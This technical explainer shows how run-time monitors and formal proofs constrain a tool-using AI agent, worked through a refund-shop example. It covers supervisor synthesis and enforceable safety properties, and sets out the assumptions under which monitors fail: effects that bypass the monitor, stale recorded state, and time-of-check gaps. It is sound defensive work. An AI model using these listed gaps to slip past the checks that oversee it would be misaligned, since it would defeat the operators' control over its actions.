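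The refund shop can avoid most of the difficulty by considering one order at a time. No condition on order 17 mentions another order, so a proof about one order covers all orders with the same price. In whole dollars, order 17 has 301 possible refund totals, and it is either read or unread and either approved or not. Software can check all 1,204 combinations instantly. A rule such as "no customer may receive more than 1,000 dollars in refunds a month" would link the orders, so the shop could no longer check them separately.

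### Unlimited orders, few at a time

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, guarantee an answer in a different way. They allow infinitely many objects but require that in every executable situation each fluent holds of fewer than some fixed number of them. In their example, a warehouse has a shipping dock and a fixed number of storage places, each with room for one item, so any number of items may pass through over time but only a limited number can be there at once.

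Some situations in such a theory differ only in which objects fill the same roles. If item 5 is on the dock and the rest of the warehouse is empty, the possibilities are the same as if item 900 were there instead. De Giacomo and colleagues group such situations together, which leaves a finite system that satisfies exactly the same temporal formulas as the infinite one. Verification is then decidable, but it is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the input.

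The refund theory isn't bounded, because orders stay read forever and so the number of read orders keeps growing. De Giacomo and colleagues give a general repair. They add the regression of "the bound still holds afterwards" to each action's precondition, and a short induction shows that the new theory is bounded. The shop's monitor would then refuse to open a new case while, say, fifty were open. They warn that this can leave an agent stuck unless some action removes facts, so the shop would need an action such as `close(o)`. It would also have to keep customers' requests out of the theory or put them in a queue of limited length, because a monitor can't stop customers from writing in.

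If `close(17)deletes the refund total with the rest of the case's data, a customer who reopens the case starts again from 0 and can receive another 300 dollars. The total must therefore be stored somewhere, and if that is a database outside the theory, the proof holds only if the agent's software reads the total back correctly. The formalism also has no built-in arithmetic. A developer could list the sums of all whole-dollar amounts up to a maximum price as facts, but this would not cover addition in general.

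*Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2016) extended the result to programs. The obstacle was that `π` can produce infinitely many remaining programs. After the agent picks order 17, the remaining program is `decide(17) ; notify(17)`; after it picks order 18, the remaining program is `decide(18) ; notify(18)`. The paper leaves the variable in the program and stores its value separately, so that `decide(o) ; notify(o)` is one remaining program whatever the value of `o`. The number of remaining programs is then finite, and it grows in proportion to the length of the program, or exponentially if the program uses concurrency.

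This allows checking statements about the procedure as well as the axioms, for instance that the agent has written to the customer whenever `handle` may stop. The result does not cover general recursion or programs that can start any number of concurrent copies of themselves. A shop with one process per order would therefore have to fix the number of processes in advance.

### Can the agent always finish?

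Even when an invariant guarantees that nothing forbidden happens, the agent may be unable to complete its task if the payment processor rejects a refund. *Synthesis* addresses this by looking for a strategy that completes the program however the environment responds.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli, in *Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, a 2026 paper, model this as a game. The agent chooses an action and any values that the program leaves open, and the environment then chooses a reaction, such as `paid` or `rejected`. The agent wins if it reaches a point where the program may stop. Consider this program for order 17, in which `Paid(17)` becomes true once a payment succeeds:

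```
get_order(17) ; (¬Paid(17)? ; refund(17,60))* ;
Paid(17)? ; send_email(17,x)
```

The method builds a *program graph*, with a node for each program that may remain to be executed and an edge for each action, and labels nodes backwards from the end. The agent has won once the email is sent, so it can win from any point where the customer has the money and only the email remains. Before the refund succeeds, the agent can only request it. The reaction `paid` leads to a winning point, but `rejected` returns the agent to the same point, which isn't labeled as winning. The labels then stop changing, which shows that the agent can't guarantee completion, because the processor could reject every attempt.

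The developer can repair the program by adding a way out, such as an email telling the customer that the payment failed. Or the developer can add an assumption about the environment, though the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. For example, if the processor rejects at most one attempt, the agent can win from the point after a rejection, and therefore from the point before it and from the start. De Giacomo and colleagues let the developer write such assumptions as a second Golog program for the environment.

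For a theory with unlimited objects, each label is a formula, and regression carries it backwards through the graph. The procedure is sound but may never stop. It always gives an answer if there are finitely many objects and the initial state is fully known. The printed formula for the backward step contains a slip. It connects an action's guard to the rest with "if … then" instead of the "and" that the definition of a winning strategy requires, so, read literally, it would count an impossible action as a winning move.

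The environment in this model only reacts to the agent. The model can't directly represent a manager revoking an approval unprompted, so the developer would have to add the manager's revocation as a possible reaction to every tool call.

Even then the agent can always finish `handle` by looking up the order, declining it and sending the email, since these actions are always possible. That strategy satisfies the definition but would be useless to the shop. To get a more helpful guarantee, the developer has to put the customer's interests into the program, for example by allowing `decline` only for items that arrived undamaged.

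### What synthesis costs

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, in the propositional case, synthesis time grows only linearly with the length of the Golog program. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces is equally expressive, but its worst case is doubly exponential because the standard method first converts the formula into a deterministic automaton. The action theory produces a large state space under either notation. Twenty true-or-false fluents already give about a million states, and each further fluent doubles the number.

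They also built a tool and tested it on a laptop with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. In each of three robot domains, they wrote one program that allowed any action at each step, one that allowed a set of subtasks in any order, and one that fixed the order of the subtasks. These are roughly the largest problems that the tool solved:

| Domain | Any action | Subtasks in any order | Subtasks in fixed order |
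|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking blocks | 8 blocks | 8 blocks | 11 blocks |
| Collecting boxes from shelves | 7 shelves | 21 shelves | 29 shelves, without reaching the limit |
| Clearing dishes from nine rooms | 6–7 dishes | 6–7 dishes | over 30 dishes |

When the program allowed any action, translating it into the temporal logic gave about the same performance as solving it directly in Golog. On the shelf problems, Golog with subtasks in any order did better than the temporal logic, even when the logic version fixed the order. Detailed programs are faster to solve because they rule out most of the possible moves, not because their graphs are smaller. With six shelves, the fixed-order program was far faster to solve than the permissive one, although its graph had 32 nodes and the permissive program's had 3.

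`handle` is closer to the detailed programs, and a shop can analyse it one order at a time, so these limits needn't be a concern. A bare list of permitted tools is closer to the permissive programs. Timing constraints add another difficulty. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, Hofmann (2023) shows that synthesis remains decidable for Golog programs with such constraints but reports that the general method doesn't scale well, so a thirty-day refund window is better handled as a fluent that an outside clock switches off.

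### Cheaper proofs

When Claßen and colleagues published their restrictions, an expert had to find the proof for any specification that didn't fit them. Language models now do much of that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published a month earlier, presents a computer-checked proof of 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems that Claude wrote in 11 days. Proving the invariants of a refund agent is a far smaller task.

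Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so a model's mistakes only waste time. The undecidability results also matter less in practice, because although they rule out a procedure that decides every question, a model may well find the extra condition that makes a particular induction succeed, as with `WasApproved`. A decision procedure still has the advantage that it can show that a statement is false. If a model searches for a week and finds no proof, the statement may be false or the model may have missed something.

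A checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 test entry points for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells formal verification, argue that when proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model of the system. In one of their examples, a translation program received a deliberately false step of algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51. The false step became provable because the program declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies the premise.

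Permission rules can also be provable only because the specification blocks the actions they govern. The mistranslated axiom `Poss(get_order(o), s) ≡ Read(o,s)` blocks every lookup and therefore every refund, so all totals stay at 0, and both "refunds never exceed the price" and the restated approval rule can be proved. A developer should therefore also prove that good outcomes are possible, for instance that some permitted history ends with `total(17,s) = 300`. That proof fails under the mistranslated axiom.

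Expert approval also doesn't guarantee that a formal statement is correct. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for writing verified programs and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, though the benchmark's creators had accepted them all. If a language model writes both the statement and the proof, it can also make the proof easier by weakening the statement, so a person should finalize the statements before the model starts on the proofs. Even then, the proofs can't establish that the axioms describe the real shop.

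The invariants are proved for the axioms, not for the monitor's code, which somebody wrote from those axioms. If the code compares `total` with 100 before adding the new amount, the monitor can allow totals that the proofs rule out, even though the proofs remain valid. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating between code and model mechanically where possible, and otherwise running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. For the shop, such a comparison means running the monitor and the axioms on thousands of random histories and investigating every call that one allows and the other forbids.

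## Blocking calls at run time

A proof about the refund axioms covers only the calls that the axioms permit, so it is useful to the shop only if software blocks all other calls. The monitor does this by storing the current value of each fluent and the remaining part of the permission program, and checking both whenever the agent requests a call.

### The check on each call

```
Stored:  v, the current values of total, Read and Approved
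         δ, the remaining program

When the agent requests a call a, the monitor refuses it if Poss(a) is false under v or if next(δ,a) is undefined. Otherwise, the monitor carries out a, replaces v with the values that the successor-state axioms give after a, and replaces δ with next(δ,a).

Somebody performs an uncontrollable action u:
  Update v and δ as in step 4.
```

Step 4 carries the values forward from one action to the next, a method known as *progression*, so a check late in a run takes about as long as an early one. Regression would instead answer the question in step 1 by working back to the initial situation, which takes longer with every action in the history.

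Suppose the agent has just looked up order 17, no approval is in force, and `decide(17) ; notify(17)` remains. The model requests `refund(17,150)`. Step 1 fails, so the monitor returns an error message and leaves the stored values unchanged. The model then requests `refund(17,60)`, which passes both steps, and only `notify(17)` remains. If the model now requests `refund(17,40)`, step 1 succeeds but step 2 fails.

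*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as an initial state, a function that decides on each request and a function that updates the state. The decision depends on the tool, its arguments and the stored state, but not on the conversation. A customer's false claim that a manager has approved order 17 may change the model's requests, but `Approved(17)` stays false, so the monitor still refuses calls that require this approval.

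### The guarantee and its five assumptions

Suppose the developer has proved that a safety rule, such as "refunds never exceed the price", holds in every situation that permitted actions can reach. The rule then holds in the real shop too, whatever the learned policy does, provided that five assumptions are true:

| Assumption | What could happen on order 17 without it |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through the monitor | The agent pays the customer through a shell command |
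| The recorded state is true | The record contains an approval that no manager gave |
| The axioms are right | An exchange pays out money that the axiom for `total` leaves out |
| Checking and execution are one indivisible step | Two requests for 100 dollars both pass while the recorded total is 0 |
| The theory includes every uncontrollable action | The customer's bank reverses the 300-dollar payment and the agent refunds 100 dollars more |

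The proof is by induction on the number of actions taken so far, and the claim is that the real history is always executable according to the theory. The claim is true at the start because there are no actions. Suppose that it is true so far, and consider the next action. Every effect passes through the monitor and the theory includes every uncontrollable action, so the next action is either a call that the monitor let through or an uncontrollable action in the theory.

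If the next action is a call, the monitor found `Poss` true under the recorded values. Those values were correct and nothing happened between the check and the call, so `Poss` was still true when the call executed. If the next action is uncontrollable, its precondition was true because the theory makes such an action possible whenever it can really occur. In both cases the longer history is executable, and the safety rule holds after every executable history. Because the axioms are right, the shop's real totals and approvals match those the theory gives for that history, so the rule holds in the shop too.

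This proof treats the learned policy only as a source of requests and assumes nothing about those requests, so it holds both for a model that makes mistakes and for one that an attacker controls.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, prove a theorem of the same form. They represent the agent's permissions as a Petri net, a model in which actions consume and produce marks that stand for things like approvals and units of budget. They also show that every assumption is necessary by describing, for each one, a system that fails without it. They think errors are most likely in the interface that translates a request into an action in the Petri net. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves a similar theorem that holds for any behaviour of the AI model, and it explicitly assumes that natural language is translated faithfully into formal terms.

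Dantas and colleagues criticise existing run-time monitors for offering only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. The monitor described here also checks one call at a time. Its guarantee covers runs of any length only because someone has already done a proof by induction over the permitted actions.

Some of the assumptions can be met by design. Gu and Zhu suggest letting human decisions take effect only through the monitor's authenticated interface. If the manager's "approve" button writes directly to the monitor's record, the record will contain every approval. Results of tool calls also return through the monitor. Whoever observes other events, such as a bank reversal, has to report them, or the monitor can query the bank before each refund. If an event arrives that the model doesn't allow at that point, Gu and Zhu's monitor stops admitting calls and alerts a person, since its record may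 no longer describe the system.

### When a harmless call leads to a forbidden payment

With the refund axioms, the monitor can judge each call by its immediate effect, because `refund` pays at once. Many payment systems put payouts in a queue first. Suppose order 17 has no approval and the agent wants to refund 150 dollars. It can ask the manager, `ask(17)`, or put the payout in the queue, `queue(17)`. Once the payout is there, the agent may cancel it, but the processor may pay it first:

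```
ask(17) | ( queue(17) ; ( cancel(17) | pay(17) ) )
```

The monitor can block `ask`, `queue` and `cancel`, but `pay` is the processor's action and is uncontrollable. The shop's rule is that the processor must not pay, and that the run must end with the agent asking the manager or cancelling the payout:

```
(π a. (a ≠ ask(17) ∧ a ≠ cancel(17) ∧ a ≠ pay(17))? ; a)* ;
(ask(17) | cancel(17))
```

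This example is from the 2012 paper on supervision by De Giacomo and colleagues, with refund actions in place of their abstract ones: `A1` is `ask`, `A2` is `queue`, `A3` is `cancel` and `U1` is `pay`. The upper program, the *agent program*, describes everything the agent and its surroundings might do. The lower one, the *supervisor program*, describes what the shop will accept.

The monitor has to block `queue(17)`, which leaves only `ask(17)`. Queueing moves no money and breaks no rule, and the run `queue(17)`, `cancel(17)` satisfies the supervisor program. But once the payout is in the queue, the monitor can't make the agent cancel it before the processor pays.

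De Giacomo and colleagues call a set of runs *controllable* if no uncontrollable action can lead out of it. More exactly, if a run in the set begins with the sequence r, and the agent program could continue r with an uncontrollable action u, then some run in the set must begin with r followed by u. The set containing only the run `ask(17)` is controllable. If we add the run `queue(17)`, `cancel(17)`, the set is no longer controllable, because the uncontrollable action `pay(17)` could follow `queue(17)` and no run in the set begins with `queue(17)`, `pay(17)`.

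The *maximally permissive supervisor* allows the largest controllable set of complete runs that both programs accept. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one. The main step is to show that any union of controllable sets is controllable. If r begins a run in the union, it begins a run in one of the original sets, and for each uncontrollable action that could come next, that set already contains a run that continues r with that action. The union of all controllable sets of runs that both programs accept is therefore the largest such set. This set may be empty. For example, if the shop removes `ask(17)` from the agent program, every remaining run starts with `queue(17)`, and the monitor has to block everything.

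De Giacomo and colleagues also give a test that the monitor can apply at each step, so it doesn't need to compute this set in advance. A controllable call passes if both programs allow it and the supervisor program also allows every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow immediately. They prove that the complete runs under this test are exactly those of the maximally permissive supervisor.

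The test can still let the agent into a dead end. Suppose that the agent has to confirm a queued payout with `confirm(17)` before the processor can pay it:

```
ask(17) | ( queue(17) ; confirm(17) ; ( cancel(17) | pay(17) ) )
```

No uncontrollable action can immediately follow `queue(17)`, so the monitor allows the call. It then has to block `confirm(17)`, and the agent is stuck because it can no longer go back and ask the manager. No rule is broken, but the customer waits indefinitely. De Giacomo and colleagues solve this by applying the search construct to the supervised program.

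### Choosing the agent program

A programmer can write a robot's agent program from the robot's code, but a learned policy has no code that spells out its behavior. If the program instead described what the model usually does, the guarantee would depend on the model continuing to do it. The safe choice is a program that allows any tool call, and any outside event in the theory, at any time.

The 2012 definitions also cover only runs that the agent program can complete, an assumption that doesn't suit this setting. Suppose the developer wants payments to require approval and writes the processor's branch as `pay(17) ; Approved(17)?`. Without approval, this branch can't finish, so the definitions exclude it and the monitor permits `queue(17)`. The processor doesn't run the developer's program, so it may then pay without approval. For agents that act without checking whether they can finish,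 De Giacomo and colleagues mention treating every point in the agent program as a permitted stopping point. The definitions then include the run that stops after `pay(17)`, so the monitor blocks `queue(17)`.

Sometimes the largest controllable set is too small to be useful. The shop requires approval at the moment of payment. Suppose a manager approves order 17 and the agent queues a payout of 150 dollars. If the manager revokes the approval before the processor pays, the payment breaks the rule. The supervisor can't block the revocation or the payment, so even the maximally permissive supervisor blocks every payout that would bring a total above 100 dollars, including approved ones. The shop could change the rule to require approval only when the payout enters the queue. Or it could change the payment system so that the payout stays in the queue until the agent calls `release(17)`. That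 call pays at once, and the monitor can refuse it if the approval has been revoked.

Gu and Zhu reach a similar conclusion about an agent that deploys software. They show that safe deployment needs a later step that the monitor can still refuse, because an incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has begun. They add this step by splitting the rollout into two phases. Computing a supervisor before deployment can therefore reveal a problem in the tools that no change to the prompt would fix.

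Gu and Zhu also point out that the most permissive monitor can interrupt an agent more often than a stricter one. Suppose an agent without approval opens a draft payout with probability a, and otherwise asks the manager. Once the draft is open, the agent requests payment with probability b, and otherwise closes the draft and asks the manager. The monitor refuses the payment request, and after any refusal the agent chooses again with the same probabilities. Opening a draft is safe, so the most permissive monitor allows it, and the expected number of refusals is ab/(1 − b). A stricter monitor that refuses drafts causes a/(1 − a) refusals on average. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, that is 4.5 refusals under the permissive monitor and 1 under the strict one, and each refusal requires another call to the model.

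One rule for choosing which safe calls a monitor should refuse uses an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A poor estimate can make the monitor more disruptive but not unsafe, because the rule only removes permissions. The calculation also assumes that the agent proposes actions with the same probabilities after a refusal as before. This may not hold for a language model, which receives the error message and may then try a different action, repeat the call or stop.

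### Rules that blocking can't enforce

A monitor can block a forbidden step, but it can't make a required step happen by blocking others. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, in a way that no later steps can repair. A tool monitor refuses the step and lets the program continue, but it can still enforce only safety properties.

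"Every refund is eventually followed by an email to the customer" isn't a safety property, because the agent could still send the email however long the customer has waited. When the agent requests `refund(17,60)`, the monitor has to allow or block the call before it can determine whether an email will follow. Blocking the refund may interfere with an agent that would have sent the email, but if the monitor allows it, the agent may pay the refund and never send one.

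A monitor can only narrow the agent's choices. After the refund, `handle` permits only the email, so the agent can't do anything else on order 17 before sending it. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a monitor can enforce a rule on a tool-using agent. The monitor must prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. It can do both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor has enough memory to recognise which histories still comply. Letting the monitor replace a call with a different one doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

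The condition about memory matters if each approval should cover only one refund. Gu and Zhu treat an approval as something an action uses up, so there can't be more approved actions than approvals. This is a safety property, but checking it for an unlimited number of approvals requires unbounded counting. The action theory therefore needs a numeric fluent that `approve(o)` increases by one. Each refund that would take the total above 100 dollars requires the fluent to be at least one and decreases it by one.

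A monitor can't always enforce a safety property, because an action it can't prevent may cause the violation. "Answer every customer within three days" is a safety property, since a late answer can't be made punctual, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule exactly if every violation becomes irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent, a program can decide whether a finite history can still be part of a compliant run, and the empty history complies.

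| Rule | What breaks it | Can the monitor enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price | a refund | yes |
| No refunds for three days after a fraud alert | a refund | yes |
| A total over 100 dollars always has approval in force | a revocation | no; it can ban totals over 100 dollars |
| Every refund is followed by an email within three days | the clock | no; it can ban refunds |
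| Every refund is eventually followed by an email | no single action | no; it can ban refunds |

The fraud alert is also uncontrollable, but it only starts the three days in which the monitor refuses refunds, so it doesn't break its rule. In the last three rows, the monitor can guarantee the rule only by enforcing a stricter one, which for the two email rules means refusing all refunds.

In some cases, software can test before deployment whether a rule is enforceable. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for rules given as finite-state machines, so it is decidable but may take a lot of computation for large machines. It is undecidable for rules given as pushdown automata, whose unlimited stack corresponds to full recursion in Golog.

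Refusing calls can't ensure that an email follows every refund. A monitor could hold back the refund until the agent has requested the email and then carry out both. Ray notes that this buffering depends on being able to delay the action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also points out that a call's result is unavailable until the tool returns. With buffering, the agent would therefore be writing to the customer before it had any confirmation of the payment. A simpler solution is to replace the two tools with one that pays the refund and sends a standard email. Alternatively, separate software can check `Final` when the agent stops and send the email if the program isn't finished.

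### Facts the agent learns along the way

The 2012 account assumes that everyone reasons from the same information throughout the run. But an agent calls `get_order` because it doesn't yet know what is in the order. *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2016) extends supervision to agents that learn facts as they act.

The main example can also be restated in terms of refunds. Suppose the customer paid for order 17 either by card or by bank transfer, and the agent can send the refund to the card or to the bank account. If it uses the method the customer paid with, the refund arrives safely. If it uses the other method, the processor may send the money to a stranger before the agent can cancel. The shop's rule is that a refund must never go to a stranger.

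The 2012 definition gives one supervisor for a customer who paid by card, which allows only the card refund, and another for a customer who paid by bank transfer, which allows only the bank refund. A monitor without the payment method can't determine which supervisor to apply. The 2016 definition gives a single supervisor for all the possibilities consistent with the available information, and that supervisor blocks both refunds.

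Now suppose the agent looks up the payment method first. Banihashemi and colleagues represent this as two actions, a query by the agent and a report from outside. The report "paid by card" has the precondition that the customer paid by card, so when it occurs, the monitor can add that fact to its information. There is still one supervisor, but it now contains two runs. In one, the agent makes the query, receives the "card" report and issues a card refund. In the other, it makes the query, receives the "bank" report and issues a bank refund. The agent gains permissions by learning new facts, without any change to the rules.

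Missing information affects preconditions too. The monitor can allow an ordinary action only if its precondition follows from what is known, but it must account for any outside event that might be possible. Suppose the approvals database is down, the agent has read order 17 and the recorded total is 0. The monitor can still allow `refund(17,60)`, because its precondition is true with or without an approval. It must refuse `refund(17,150)`, because that precondition depends on whether there is an approval, which the monitor can't check. The monitor must also treat an action as uncontrollable unless it can establish that it could block the action. A payout that is cancellable with one processor but not another counts as uncancellable until the agent finds out which processor the order uses.

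The monitor must also be able to work out which program remains. *Online Situation-Determined Agents and their Supervision* (2016) proves that it can do so if the program is known to be situation-determined and the remaining program is known after every outside event. If a report could come from either of two branches, a developer can usually satisfy the second condition by giving the report a different name in each branch.

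All of this relies on reports being true. If the lookup returns "card" for a customer who paid by bank transfer, the monitor will allow the dangerous refund and block the safe one.

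## When the recorded state or the model is wrong

The guarantee for a monitored agent assumes that the monitor's stored values match the shop and that the axioms include every effect. In a running shop, both assumptions fail from time to time. Here are four ways in which the record of order 17 can drift from the facts:

| What happened | Recorded | True | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager revokes approval after the monitor's check but before the payment | approved | not approved | 150 dollars go out without approval |
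| `refund(17,60)` times out after the processor has paid, and the monitor counts it as a failure | total 0 | total 60 | a retry brings the total to 120 |
| An employee refunds 60 dollars, and the update reaches the monitor late | total 0 | total 60 | `refund(17,100)` brings it to 160 |
| An exchange pays back 80 dollars, and the axiom for `total` omits exchanges | total 0 | total 80 | `refund(17,100)` brings it to 180 |

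A call can also partly succeed. If a refund is split equally between a card and a gift voucher, the card payment might go through without the voucher payment.

### Reading the state afresh

The monitor can query the database just before each decision instead of relying on the values that progression predicts. This requires one query per call, and the data can still change between the query and the payment. Programmers call the resulting fault a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error.

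In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in 66 tasks from a benchmark with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools. In 56 tasks, the reference solution reads something and later relies on it not having changed. In the chat environment, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the read and the call that relied on it. Combining the two calls into one tool cut this to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the next call. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found only 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. There is little research on the problem. A July survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only this paper and a follow-up on browser agents.

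A manager can still revoke an approval in the 0.07 seconds between the check and the update. To close this gap completely, the payment tool can make the check part of the database update, as in "raise the total from 60 to 100 if it is still 60 and approval is in force". The database then rejects the update if either fact has changed. This works only for facts the database can lock, which excludes anything held by the customer's bank.

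A new query can also return data older than the prediction. Many databases keep several copies and update them one after another, so a query just after a 60-dollar refund may return a total of 0. Using the larger of the predicted and queried totals is safer, but the result can still be too low. If an employee has also refunded 50 dollars, the prediction may be 60 and the queried copy may contain 50, while the true total is 110. Querying the main copy avoids this but is usually slower.

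*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows how little work fresh reads can take. It describes a tool for coding agents, which often call files or program modules that don't exist. In 4,398 recorded runs, 9,595 of 120,801 calls had this fault, and at least one such call appeared in 46.6 per cent of the failed runs and 32.3 per cent of the successful ones. The tool intercepts each call, works out from its text which facts must hold for it to run, and checks them in the live workspace. For example, `python reproduce.py` requires that the file exist in the current directory. These facts are preconditions in the physical sense, but nobody has to write an axiom for each, because the tool derives them from the call.

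Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 human-labelled calls, of which 1,401 relied on a false assumption. It flagged 1,075 calls, 94.0 per cent of them correctly, and caught 72.2 per cent of the bad calls. The median check took 1.50 milliseconds, while language-model judges took 14 to 18 seconds and were less accurate. A version that flagged every assumption without looking at the workspace caught nearly all the bad calls, but also flagged 995 of the 1,107 good ones.

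In a trial on 79 tasks where StateMirror had found a false assumption, blocking the call and explaining the problem cut the agent's time by 15.8 per cent and its token use by 11.8 per cent. The agent solved 48 tasks with or without this intervention.

When StateMirror can't determine whether a fact holds, it lets the call through. That is reasonable for a coding agent, because a call that names a missing file usually returns an error. A refund monitor should block the call instead, because a wrong payment goes through without any error. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) mentions a robot monitor that reports "unknown" when evidence is missing, which at least distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that all is well.

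### Checking that a call took effect

An error message after a refund doesn't prove that the refund failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool wrapper for such cases. If a reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits, then runs a read-only check for the intended effect. It reports success if the effect is present, resends the call if it is absent, and waits longer if the check is inconclusive. Each attempt carries an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The check has to cover the whole effect, because an invoice record may exist with its amount missing.

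The comparison between the wrapper and an agent that retries immediately used 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, calls had a 35 per cent chance of timing out after dispatch and a 25 per cent chance of becoming visible late, with lower chances of partial success and of conflict with another change.

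At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72 to 20 per cent on the account task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the invoice task. At the lowest level, it fell to zero from 20 per cent on the account task and 32 per cent on the invoice task. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in all six settings, but in their own tests the p-value is below the usual 5 per cent threshold in only four. They also report 100 per cent success on the account task at every fault level, but if a duplicate counts as a violation, safe success at the highest level was at most 80 per cent.

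A separate run on the account task, at the middle fault level, included a version that checks but never retries:

| Method | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking accounts for the improvement, and retrying added nothing measurable. Retrying may not have helped because the printed algorithm, with the single retry that the tests allowed, resends the call and returns "failure" without reading the reply. If the tested code did the same, the agent would sometimes have received a failure report for an action that had worked, and might have requested it again.

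A monitor that counts each refund when the agent requests it should keep a timed-out refund in the total until a check shows that the processor didn't pay it. If the refund was 60 dollars, the monitor blocks a retry before that check, because the total would reach 120. But a retry of a 40-dollar refund would bring the total only to 80, so the monitor allows it. Although the retry breaks no rule, the customer receives 40 dollars too much if the processor had already paid the first refund.

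Idempotency keys prevent this if each key identifies a single intended call. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time slot. Two separate refunds of 40 dollars in one slot would share a key, and the customer would get only one. A retry that falls into the next slot would have a new key, and the customer could be paid twice. It is safer for the monitor to issue one identifier for each permitted call and reuse it for every retry.

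These measures require a hand-written check for each tool, extra reads and some waiting, but the action theory itself can stay simple. Hofmann describes a way to map a high-level Golog program, whose actions always work, to a detailed program whose actions may fail, and gives a formal condition under which the two are equivalent. In the shop, `refund(o,m)` could stand for a small program that sends the payment, waits, checks and resends.

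### Execution monitoring and recovery

A check on one call finds only the effects that somebody expected of it. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998), in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, compare the robot's model with the world after every step, whatever caused the difference. If an outside event has changed the expected situation s into `s1`, the monitor asks whether the change matters to the remaining program δ:

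```
Relevant(δ,s,s1) ≡ ¬∃s2 Do(δ,s1,s2)
```

Here `Do(δ,s1,s2)` means that δ, started in `s1`, can finish in `s2`. A change is therefore relevant exactly when δ can no longer finish. The monitor then searches for the shortest sequence of actions that lets δ finish again and puts that sequence in front of δ. The programmer ends the program with a test of the goal, so that a repaired program can't finish with the wrong result.

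In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell "rome" while an intruder moves blocks around. When the intruder covers a few blocks, enough others remain free and the robot carries on. When the intruder covers the last free "o", the robot moves the block on top of it to the table and continues.

A refund program can be harder to repair than a tower-building program because the agent may lack the permission or the tool to fix it. Suppose the remaining program is `refund(17,150) ; notify(17)` and a manager revokes the approval. The program can't finish, and the shortest repair is `approve(17)`, which the agent must not perform. The search for a repair should therefore use only the agent's own tools, and every corrective call has to pass the monitor too. In this example there is no permitted repair, so the software has to call a person. It also has to call a person after a double payment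 if the shop has no tool for getting money back.

The relevance test can also miss a change that matters. If an employee has already refunded 40 dollars and the agent's program still contains `refund(17,40)`, the program can finish, and the customer gets the money twice unless the goal test rules that out. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their recovery procedure, which doesn't detect helpful outside events and so may keep working towards a goal that somebody has already achieved.

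"Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs" assumes that the robot observes every outside action. Since a robot usually observes only the results, the paper suggests inventing a fictitious action for each fluent that has changed unexpectedly. If the axioms predict a total of 0 on order 17 and the database contains 80, the monitor can record an action that sets the total to 80 and continue from there. A log of these corrections can also help find errors in the axioms. If most of the corrections follow an exchange, the axiom for `total` probably omits exchanges. But the comparison finds nothing if the database has the same error as the prediction, for example because nobody entered a refund granted by telephone.

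*ConditionNET* (2025) makes the same comparison with a trained model that classifies images of a robot's surroundings as matching an action's precondition or its effect. When a person pushed the robot so that it failed to pick up a cloth, the model detected that the scene still matched the precondition when it should have matched the effect, and the robot tried again. When a person pulled the robot and caused a spill, the monitor reported nothing until the movement was over, because it had no expected state for the middle of an action. Checking the state after an action limits further damage, but it is too late to stop an agent from sending a mistaken payment.

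### True preconditions and known ones

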